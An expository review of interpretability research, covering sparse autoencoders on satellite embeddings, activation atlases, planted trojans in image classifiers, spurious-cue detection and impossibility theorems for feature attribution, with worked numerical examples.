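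Google's AlphaEarth gives every ten-metre pixel 64 numbers per year, computed from optical and radar images of the pixel and its surroundings. Google also trained the model to reconstruct other data from these numbers, including surface temperature, climate and elevation. Tessera gives each pixel 128 numbers without using data from neighbouring pixels. It was trained to produce the same numbers from two random selections of a year's cloud-free observations of a pixel.

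Benson and colleagues trained SAEs on both sets of embeddings, using 100,000 patches of land from around the world. Each patch was 64 by 64 pixels, and another 100,000 were kept for testing. The main SAEs had a dictionary of 1,024 directions and used about 16 of them per pixel. The alignment results below come from a "Matryoshka" SAE trained on AlphaEarth. Its first 205 directions must reconstruct the embedding without the others, which encourages them to represent broad concepts.

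### How well do the features match the maps?

Benson and colleagues sorted the classes of all 14 maps into 20 concept groups, such as forest, water and cropland. For each SAE feature and each class, they calculated the AUROC (the AUC from the tests of LINE), which here is the chance that a pixel of the class activates the feature more than another pixel does, with a tie counting as half. Here is a small example for water, with invented activations:

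```
water pixels    3   2   0   0
other pixels    1   0   0   0
```

There are 16 ways to pair a water pixel with a non-water pixel. The water pixels with activations of 3 and 2 have the higher activation in all their pairs, which counts as 8. Each of the other two water pixels has a lower activation than the pixel at 1 and ties with the three at 0. Each tie counts as half, so these two water pixels add 1.5 each. The total is 11, so the AUROC is 11/16, or about 0.69.

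A feature that is active everywhere except on water would score below 0.5 for water. Such a feature still helps distinguish water, so the researchers replaced any score A below 0.5 with 1 − A. They counted a feature as matching a group if it scored at least 0.65 on any class in the group. The feature in the example therefore matches water, although it is inactive on half the water pixels.

Excluding features that separated no class better than chance left 672. Of these, 80% matched no group and 8% matched exactly one. The raw AlphaEarth dimensions matched a median of 12 groups each.

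This makes the SAE features look much more specific, but few of them could be named. Only 136 matched any group, and about 54 of those matched just one, while the rest matched more than one. Some features match several groups because the groups themselves overlap. Peaty soils often occur in wetlands, for example, so a perfect wetland detector could also match a soil class. For the same reason, a raw dimension with 12 matches doesn't necessarily respond to 12 unrelated things.

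The raw dimensions were also better detectors. Benson and colleagues picked the most specific SAE feature and the most specific raw dimension for each group. The raw dimensions had an average AUROC of 0.84 on their own group, compared with 0.75 for the SAE features, but they still matched a median of 8 groups.

### A random dictionary is just as specific

Benson and colleagues also ran the control that Korznikov and colleagues had used on language models, an SAE with a frozen random dictionary.

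| | Trained dictionary | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features matching no group | 80% | 76% |
| Features matching one group | 8% | 13% |
| Features matching several groups | 12% | 11% |
| Variation left unexplained | 3% | 22% |

By this test, the random dictionary is at least as good as the trained one. More of its features also match something, 234 compared with 136. On Tessera, 97% of its features match at most one group, compared with 93% of the trained SAE's.

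Sparsity explains the similarity. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of a class and nowhere else. It wins every pair that includes one of those active pixels and ties in the rest, so its AUROC is

p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2

To reach 0.65, a feature has to be active on 30% of the class. When each pixel uses 16 of 1,024 features, the average feature is active on only 1.6% of pixels. Even if those pixels all belong to one class, they make up 30% of it only if the class covers about 5% of the land or less. Most features will therefore match no class, whichever directions are in the dictionary. Raw dimensions don't have this limit because they have a value for every pixel.

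Training greatly improves reconstruction. The best trained SAE left 2.7% of the variation in AlphaEarth unexplained, compared with 22% for the random dictionary. On Tessera, the figures were 8.4% and 47%. The trained directions therefore fit the embeddings, but this doesn't show that each one stands for something a person could name. For example, principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, left 12% of AlphaEarth unexplained when the researchers chose the best 16 components for each pixel. Yet a typical component matched 9 groups.

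The trained features that contribute most to the total squared activation mainly reflect where in the world a pixel is. Six of them account for 40% of that total. Each of the six covers one region, and they largely follow the leading principal components.

Other measures favour the trained dictionary slightly. At a lower threshold of 0.60, 140 of 159 map classes had at least one matching feature in a trained SAE, compared with 129 in the random dictionary and 151 among the raw dimensions. These are single training runs, so the trained SAE's lead of 11 classes over the random dictionary could partly be luck.

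### Finding sub-types and flagging unfamiliar pixels

Features that each respond to part of a broad class such as "forest" might reveal types of forest that the maps don't distinguish. Benson and colleagues picked three features that respond to woody vegetation and looked at the 2,000 patches that activated each one most. For one feature, 80% of the patches were in tropical rainforest climates. For another, 91% were in subarctic or cool continental climates. The third was most active in dry savanna and shrubland.

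These look like three types of vegetation, but they may differ only in location. To check, the researchers divided all forest patches among up to six features and compared the result with 50 random divisions into compact areas of the same sizes. The random divisions agreed with maps of natural vegetation and ecological regions about as well as the features did (p = 0.14 and p = 0.31).

The random dictionary also had features concentrated in the same climates. Its best features had 98–99% of their top patches in the matching climate zones, compared with 93–96% for the best trained features. But its dry-savanna feature was confined to the Sahel and missed southern Africa, South America and Australia, whereas the trained features covered much more of their zones. The trained features also varied within a patch, so they may follow the vegetation more closely, but testing this would require field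 data.

The second application was to warn users when a model is applied to unfamiliar land. A common method measures how far a new pixel's embedding is from the nearest training pixels. This can fail if a dimension is polysemantic. If forest and water both give a value of 5, the distance between them is 0, and the method will not flag a lake as unfamiliar to a model trained on forest. With separate features for forest and water, the pixels become (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are about 7.1 apart.

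Benson and colleagues tested this on models that predict tree height or ground elevation. They trained each model in one set of places and tested it in others, 88 times per target. For tree height, distances between SAE codes ranked the model's errors better than distances between raw embeddings in 77 tests on AlphaEarth and 75 on Tessera. For elevation, they did so in 41 tests on AlphaEarth and 49 on Tessera, about as often as expected by chance.

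Even the success with tree height doesn't show that the learned features helped. On AlphaEarth, an untrained code made from random directions improved the ranking just as much. On Tessera, it gave about a third of the improvement, so the learned dictionary may have contributed there. The SAE method also adds some warnings and drops others. When the model had no training data from Europe, the SAE method flagged 526 of 6,910 European pixels that the ordinary method had accepted, but it accepted 271 that the ordinary method had flagged, so someone who used it alone would lose those warnings.

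### Following fires and crops from year to year

A feature that marks a region should stay active there every year, whereas one that responds to burned land should become active only after a fire. Young and Keshav (2026) use this difference in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*. They trained a separate SAE for each region and compared its features with dated records of changes on the ground.

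They started with the Dixie Fire, which burned part of northern California in 2021. For each feature and year, they subtracted its average activation on nearby unburned pixels from its average on burned pixels. They kept a feature if this difference was large in the year after the fire, small in every year before it, and less than half as large from the third year on. Of the 1,024 features, 32 met these criteria. The average activation of these 32 separated burned from unburned pixels with an AUROC of 0.914.

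The researchers then applied the method to 14 sets of disturbances on six continents, including storms, logging, landslides and new reservoirs. In each set, they chose features using some of the events and tested them on others. The chosen features peaked in the expected year or pair of years for 85% of the test events. Random groups of features from the same dictionary typically did so for between 14% and 46%, depending on the set. The result was weakest for fires in southeastern Australia, where the chosen features peaked at the expected time for 62% of the test events and a few of the 200 random groups did at least as well.

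This is stronger evidence for a name than a match with one year's map, because location alone can't explain it. However, Young and Keshav took their random groups from the trained dictionary and didn't search a random dictionary for features that pass the same fire test. Such a search might well succeed, because among 1,024 random directions a few will point partly towards any difference that the embedding contains. The study shows that the embeddings record fires and that some features follow them, but it doesn't show that finding those features required a trained dictionary.

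The name "fire" also fits the group better than it fits any single feature. When Young and Keshav retrained the SAE from different random starts, the closest matches between individual features had a median cosine similarity of 0.63. The average directions of the fire groups matched more closely, with similarities of 0.93 to 0.96.

They also tested whether a classifier would use the group by training a simple one to find burned pixels from the embeddings, then subtracting the 32 features' contribution. Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random features had almost no effect. The random features may have contributed less to these embeddings to begin with, so this comparison may slightly overstate the fire group's importance. But removing the group didn't harm classifiers for slope direction or for trees and grass, so the effect does seem specific to fire.

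Crops provide the clearest example of a single feature with a good name. On one tile of Iowa farmland, the highest 2% of values on raw dimension 47 were mostly developed land, and the lowest 2% were mostly maize. One SAE feature was active on 40% of the tile, and 91% of those pixels were maize. Since maize covered 45% of the tile, the feature was active on about 81% of the maize (0.40 × 0.91 / 0.45) and about 7% of the other land. Treated as an on-off signal, it would have an AUROC of about 0.87 on this tile, far above the 0.65 that Benson and colleagues required.

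The feature's activity also changed with the crop. In fields that farmers switched from maize to soy, the share of pixels that activated the maize feature fell from 82% to 5%, while the share that activated the soy feature rose from 5% to 83%. The activity of a feature that recognised only the fields' location or soil would not have changed.

The two studies are compatible. Young and Keshav looked for features that follow a known event or crop, and found some. Benson and colleagues checked all the features in a worldwide dictionary and found that about a fifth match a map. The fire search on the Dixie tile doesn't show what, if anything, the 992 features that failed it represent.

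Sometimes a search for a feature fails because the embedding hardly records what the feature would represent. For small fires in the southeastern United States, where plants regrow within a year, Young and Keshav found 15 features in Tessera and none in AlphaEarth. The raw embeddings showed the same gap. After a fire, the difference between burned and unburned land was typically 1.56 times its largest earlier value in Tessera, but only 1.09 times in AlphaEarth. However, AlphaEarth separated maize from soy more than twice as clearly as Tessera did. Both researchers helped to develop Tessera, but they report results that favour each product.

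### Choosing the concepts in advance

Another approach is to start with the names, using a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for each concept on a named list and then uses only those scores to choose a class. Mondal and colleagues built one for six kinds of industrial site, such as coal power plants. A language model lists the visible parts of each kind of site, and a second model, which takes images as input, estimates whether each part is present. The score for each kind of site is the average of these estimates.

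The second model's self-reported confidence scores were of little use because they barely varied. They were at least 0.9 for 98.7% of its 35,200 answers, and averaged 0.934 for parts it classified as present and 0.933 for parts it classified as absent. The researchers therefore used the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "yes" and "no". They also zoomed in on small parts, because a chimney almost disappears when an image covering four square kilometres is shrunk to the size the model accepts. On 800 images from the United States, India and China, their method beat the best comparable one by more than 10 points on the F1-score.

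They chose industrial sites because these have recognisable parts. Most land-cover classes in EuroSAT and BigEarthNet don't, so a useful list of parts for "forest" or "pasture" is much harder to write. The method also builds a classifier from named judgements rather than naming the features inside an existing network, and the model that makes those judgements has unnamed features of its own. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) goes beyond land cover and uses visual concepts to explain social and economic conditions.

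Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, matched words to the output of models that receive only a latitude and longitude. They trained a text model on captions that GPT-4o had written for about 10 million satellite images, so that the numbers it produced for a caption would resemble those the location model produced for the same place. They could then describe a place as a mixture of a few words from a list of 2,000 nouns. The list came from the captions, so the method can't name anything that GPT-4o rarely mentioned.

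It is also hard to check whether a concept-based explanation points to the right part of an image. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) notes that the necessary reference data rarely exist, because a label for a whole scene doesn't mark which part of it matters.

### What could an unmatched feature be?

The SAE that Benson and colleagues trained on AlphaEarth had more than 500 features that matched no group. Some of them may be good detectors of narrower categories. For example, a feature active only on one type of forest that covers a fifth of all forest pixels would have an AUROC of only 0.6 for "forest" and count as unmatched, even though every pixel it is active on is forest. Measuring the share of each feature's active pixels that belong to one class would reveal such cases.

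Other features may respond to real patterns that the maps leave out. Young and Keshav found a feature with 91% of its active pixels on south-facing slopes, which cover 55% of the whole tile, but none of the 20 concept groups is for slope direction. Some of the most visually consistent features that Betti and colleagues found correspond to flaws in satellite images around Greenland. No land-cover map would include these flaws, but a user would want to know about them.

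Many unmatched features could also be arbitrary. The random dictionary had about 740 unmatched features, so a large number of them is not evidence of undiscovered concepts. A feature is more worth studying if it reappears when researchers retrain the SAE, or if it changes when the land does, as the maize feature did.

A matched feature can still have the wrong name. Storms, bark beetles and logging all remove trees suddenly, and Young and Keshav found that largely the same features respond to all three. A researcher who had only a map of logging would find that the features matched it well and might name them "logging", but "sudden loss of trees" would be more accurate. Someone who used these features to look for illegal logging would also find storm damage.

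Errors in the maps can make features look worse or better than they are. Young and Keshav expect most errors to make them look worse, but acknowledge that this assumes the map's errors are unrelated to the embedding's. Many land-cover maps come from the same satellites as the embeddings. If irrigated lawns look like crops in the satellite data, both the map and the feature may count them as cropland, and the shared mistake will be scored as a match. Checking a sample of the places in detailed aerial photographs, or on the ground, would reveal the mistake.

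## Can known features reveal a network's flaws or predict its errors?

The most practical test of a feature is whether knowing about it helps someone predict the network's mistakes. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They mapped the features in InceptionV1, used the map to guess which objects would cause mistakes, pasted those objects into photographs, and counted how often the predicted mistakes occurred.

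### Predicting mistakes from an activation atlas

An activation atlas shows which combinations of activations occur in a layer. The researchers made it in four steps:

1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each.
2. A program called UMAP placed the million lists of activations on a flat sheet, with similar lists close together.
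3. They divided the sheet into a grid and averaged the lists in each cell.
4. They used feature visualisation to synthesise an image for each average.

In a middle layer, the resulting images changed from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, and then to bare ground, sand and water.

To estimate how much a cell supports a class, they multiplied each of its average activations by the gradient of the class's score with respect to that activation, then added the products. Suppose a cell has average activations of 3 and 1, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2 for "great white shark" and 0.1 and 0.4 for "grey whale". The cell adds 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 to the shark's score and 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 to the whale's, so it favours the shark. Sorting the cells by the difference between the two totals shows what the network uses to tell the classes apart.

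One cell that favoured the label "great white shark" looked like part of a baseball. The network seemed to use the same signal for the red stitching on a ball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a grey whale should make the network label the picture "great white shark". A small baseball did this, while a larger one changed the label to "baseball".

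Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the predicted wrong answer in about two-fifths of the photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph.

This is good evidence that features can predict behaviour, because the researchers used the atlas to predict the mistakes before anyone had looked for them. But the success rate covers only patches that seemed worth trying, and the researchers say that not every pair of classes suggests one. They compared the patches with random noise to check that the patches weren't just hiding the whale. An ordinary object, such as a shoe, would have been a stronger control. Patches that a program has optimised to fool a network work far more reliably, although it can be harder to say why.

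### Can people find a flaw that researchers have planted?

The atlas experiment can't show how many flaws the researchers missed, because nobody has a complete list of InceptionV1's flaws. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws in a network. *What Do You See?* (2020) tested seven explanation methods on 36 networks with planted flaws. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such methods help people identify planted flaws.

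They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a few altered pictures or labels, so that it learned 12 trojans. A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong answer:

| Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch in the picture | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | An elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
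| An object that occurs naturally | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 points. Nine tools then synthesised or selected images meant to reveal each trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best single tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time, which means they recognised the trigger about 42% of the time after correcting for guessing. The 2017 feature visualisation method showed no convincing success, and no tool was generally successful with the style triggers.

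Images of hidden units helped less than images of the output unit for the wrong answer, even though Casper and colleagues had picked the ten hidden units that raised that output most. They suggest that the network spreads a trigger over several units and that many of the ten also respond to features unrelated to the trojan.

They also gave 16 attribution methods pictures that contained the patches. Most struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

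In some ways this test is easier than checking a real network. The researchers specified which wrong answer to investigate with the tools, and participants chose the trigger from eight options that included the correct one. Someone checking an unfamiliar ImageNet network would have 1,000 classes to investigate and no such list. Networks also tend to learn planted links unusually strongly.

Later tools did better. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry, RFLA-Gen2, set a new record on the 12 trojans. The network also contained four secret trojans, each triggered by a natural object, and the competitors had to identify them without a list of options:

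| Entry | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct trigger* | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

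The column headings are the wrong answers that the triggers produce. Some of the wrong guesses make sense, because a network could easily associate boxing gloves with punching bags without anyone planting the link. Telling a planted link from an ordinary one is much easier with a second network that lacks the flaw, and both entries that found all four triggers used such a network.

TextCAVs, for example, uses CLIP's representation of a word to turn it into a direction in the network's activations. It then measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction, and looks for words to which the flawed network is much more sensitive than the ordinary one. A company that has trained only one network may have nothing to compare it with. Even an independently trained network could share a flaw that comes from the training pictures.

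### Flaws that a comparison still misses

Having ordinary networks for comparison doesn't guarantee success. For *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) compared 24 unusual ResNet-50 networks with 12 ordinary ones. For each picture they computed

score = average difference from the ordinary networks' maps / average difference among the ordinary networks' maps

If the ordinary maps typically differ by 0.20 and the new one differs from them by 0.26, the score is 1.3. A method detected a network if the network's average score over 50 random pictures was higher than that of every ordinary network. A thirteenth ordinary network would be detected by chance about 1 time in 13.

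All the methods detected most of the networks whose accuracy had clearly fallen, but a normal accuracy test would reveal those too. These are the numbers of subtler flaws they detected:

| Method | Planted triggers (6 networks) | Class number printed on training pictures (4) | One class left out of training (3) | Faces blurred in training (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
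| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures, which are synthetic images based on a layer's response to a photograph, were the best method for planted triggers. Integrated gradients came last for the triggers but first for the printed numbers, so choosing a single method in advance would be risky.

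A network trained without pictures of backpacks gets every backpack wrong, yet no method detected this flaw. One reason is that 50 random pictures from 1,000 classes have only about a 5% chance of including a backpack. But when Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the methods' scores were higher on pictures of the missing class than on others, most methods did little better than chance. The attribution methods did much better with planted triggers. They separated pictures that contained the trigger from others almost perfectly, so they work well for a user who already has pictures containing the trigger.

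### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

A spurious cue is a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training pictures but has no real connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has to check a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the picture, but the engineer has no reason to suspect the tag.

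They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a cue (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the pictures in one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures the network had put in other classes and required more than 85% of them to switch to the cue's class. For ordinary networks, fewer than 10% could switch.

When the tag was present, the attribution maps of networks that relied on it did highlight it. Unfortunately, so did the maps of networks that ignored it. The numbers below measure how closely a map resembles one that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical:

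| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network did not use it than when it did. The tag's sharp edges may cause these methods to highlight it whether or not the network uses it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the network relied on it.

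The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew about the possible cues and others didn't. These are the median answers for the network that relied on a cue:

| Explanation shown | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

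Only people who used TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works when the user doesn't know what to look for. However, SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have made people who hadn't been told about the cues more doubtful of the flawed network. Those who saw either explanation gave it a median rating of 3 and an ordinary network 4, while those who saw no explanation gave both networks 4. A rating of 3 still wouldn't stop a hospital from using the network.

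*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown spurious cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

### Letting a program form the suspicion

If people don't know which cue to suspect, a program could propose many. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used a language model that proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures to test it, and settles on a description. The model then generates new pictures with and without the cue. If the network's scores for the two sets don't differ as predicted, the model starts again, up to ten times.

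The program found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, trained to detect objects for self-driving cars, relies on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. Someone crossing elsewhere would presumably be harder for YOLOv8 to detect. The program used only pictures and output scores, without examining any hidden units, so it is a serious competitor to methods that identify internal features.

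Li and colleagues also built 130 artificial test systems with known cues. On those with the strongest cues, another language model chose the program's descriptions over those of three simpler methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They then built ten systems with two cues each. Five needed both cues, such as a wooden bench *and* a beach, and the program found both in four of them. For the other five, either cue was enough, such as a wooden bench *or* a beach. The program found both cues in only one of the five, probably because it stopped looking once it had found a cue that worked.

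Other programs search transformers for spurious cues more directly. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one patch at a time and finds that networks with the same design can differ substantially in their reliance on spurious cues, depending on how they were trained. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for features that a network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in an unbiased setting. This method needs no human labels for the cues, but someone still has to judge the results because a rare feature can be legitimate.

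### Why it is harder to show that a feature is absent

One picture can show that a baseball can fool a network, but researchers would have to rule out every other object and combination of objects to show that nothing else can. With 1,000 possible cues, there are 499,500 pairs. Pairs matter because one of the planted trojans made the network label an image "orangutan" only when a green star appeared on a *wallet*, so testing the star on other objects would not have exposed it.

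A collection of test pictures can rule out only flaws that would show up in it. If a cue appears in a share p of pictures, the chance of never seeing it in n random pictures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a cue appears in a fraction p of pictures, the chance of finding no example among n random pictures falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none among ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only cues that appear in more than about 1 in 17,000 similar pictures. It gives no evidence about cues that never appear in such pictures, like a new road sign. Activation atlases have the same limitation, because they show only combinations of activations that occur in the sampled pictures.

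Searching the network's internal signals can also miss flaws. A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary may lack the relevant direction, or the direction may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The information may also be spread over many units, as gender was in the face-recognition network.

A classifier trained on the whole layer can find information that is spread out in this way, but only if someone has thought of the cue and labelled examples of it. Even then, a failure isn't conclusive. Suppose two units are both on or both off when a tag is absent, and exactly one is on when it is present:

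```
tag absent     (0, 0)   (1, 1)
tag present    (1, 0)   (0, 1)
```

No weighted sum of the two units separates these cases, because a sum that exceeds a positive threshold for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is even higher for (1, 1). A simple classifier that relies on such a sum would therefore not find the tag, although a later layer could easily read it.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a flaw doesn't exist, unless the researchers know how often the same search finds flaws of that kind. They can measure this by planting flaws, but only for the kinds they think to plant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety. In "Interpretability team priorities update", Jack Lindsey (December 2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes safety work that can produce results within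 18 months over complete explanations of networks, which have proved difficult.

### A proof about attribution methods

A network may still use a tag that has an attribution of zero on an attribution map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, it is unsafe to infer from zero attribution that a network ignores an input feature. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. An input feature here is a single number that the network receives, such as a pixel's brightness.

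The proof covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for this picture and its average output for a baseline, such as a black picture.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

It also assumes that the pixel can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. The network must also come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks are generally this flexible.

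A single pixel is enough to show the idea. Suppose its brightness is 60, the baseline is 0, and we want to know what happens between 40 and 80. Here are the outputs of three networks, which change in straight lines between these values:

| Brightness | 0 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Network B | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Network C | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

With only one pixel, completeness fixes its attribution at 6 − 0 = 6 in all three networks. But brightening the pixel from 60 has no effect on A's output, raises B's and lowers C's. The attribution depends on how the network behaves all the way from the baseline, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change near 60. The gradient at 60 distinguishes the networks, since it is 0 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.1 for C.

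The general result concerns any rule that uses a pixel's attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output depends on this pixel" and "it doesn't". The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right across all networks with the first behaviour, and its specificity is the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee anything better. The result extends to groups of pixels.

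Like the proof about feature visualisation by Geirhos and colleagues, this one concerns the worst case, which trained networks might not reach. The researchers therefore tested networks trained on three collections of small pictures. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing, but so did the gradient and other methods that the theorem doesn't cover. These tests used individual pixels, which rarely matter much to a picture's class, so the results are weaker evidence about maps that highlight a whole tag.

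*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that vary together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Land-cover networks may well face this problem, since their spectral bands are often strongly correlated.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and testing the network directly. To find out whether the output responds to a pixel, a user can try n random values and see whether the output changes. If L is the steepest rate at which the output can change, δ is the width of the range, and ε is the smallest change that matters, the chance of catching such a change is

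1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and δ = 0.5, each try has a 4% chance of success, so 57 tries have a 90% chance of at least one success. If all 57 fail, that is evidence that the response is absent, but only for a named pixel, a limited range and a known L. The number of tries needed also rises exponentially with the number of pixels. One example with ten pixels needs roughly 20,000 runs of the network.

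### Using SAEs to decide what to test

Researchers must suspect a particular concept before they can test it directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are best at finding concepts to test. They call a concept "unknown" if the user couldn't have named it in advance as the answer, even if it is familiar once the SAE reveals it.

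They make this distinction to explain conflicting results from language models. SAEs have done poorly when researchers already had a concept in mind. In one comparison of 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's original activations. This is unsurprising, since an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations. Prompting a model to write about a chosen subject also worked better than editing an SAE feature. But SAEs have been useful for open questions, such as which concepts in news headlines predict how many people click on them.

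The argument also makes sense for image networks, though the evidence is thinner. *BlueGlass* (2025) trained an SAE on the object detector Grounding DINO and found a feature that responds strongly to hands, which it interprets as a spurious correlation. Few people would have thought to search for hands. But the top-activating images can't show that the feature is a flaw, because representing hands is useful for object detection. The next step would be to paint the hands out of pictures of objects such as cups and phones, and count how many of the objects the detector then misses.

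SAEs may also help predict where errors will occur without explaining why. They did so for tree height in unfamiliar places, although on AlphaEarth random directions worked just as well. None of the planted-flaw experiments tested an SAE. Adding an SAE to the trojan benchmark would show how often the planted trigger appears among the SAE's features, and how many harmless features a person would have to check before finding it.
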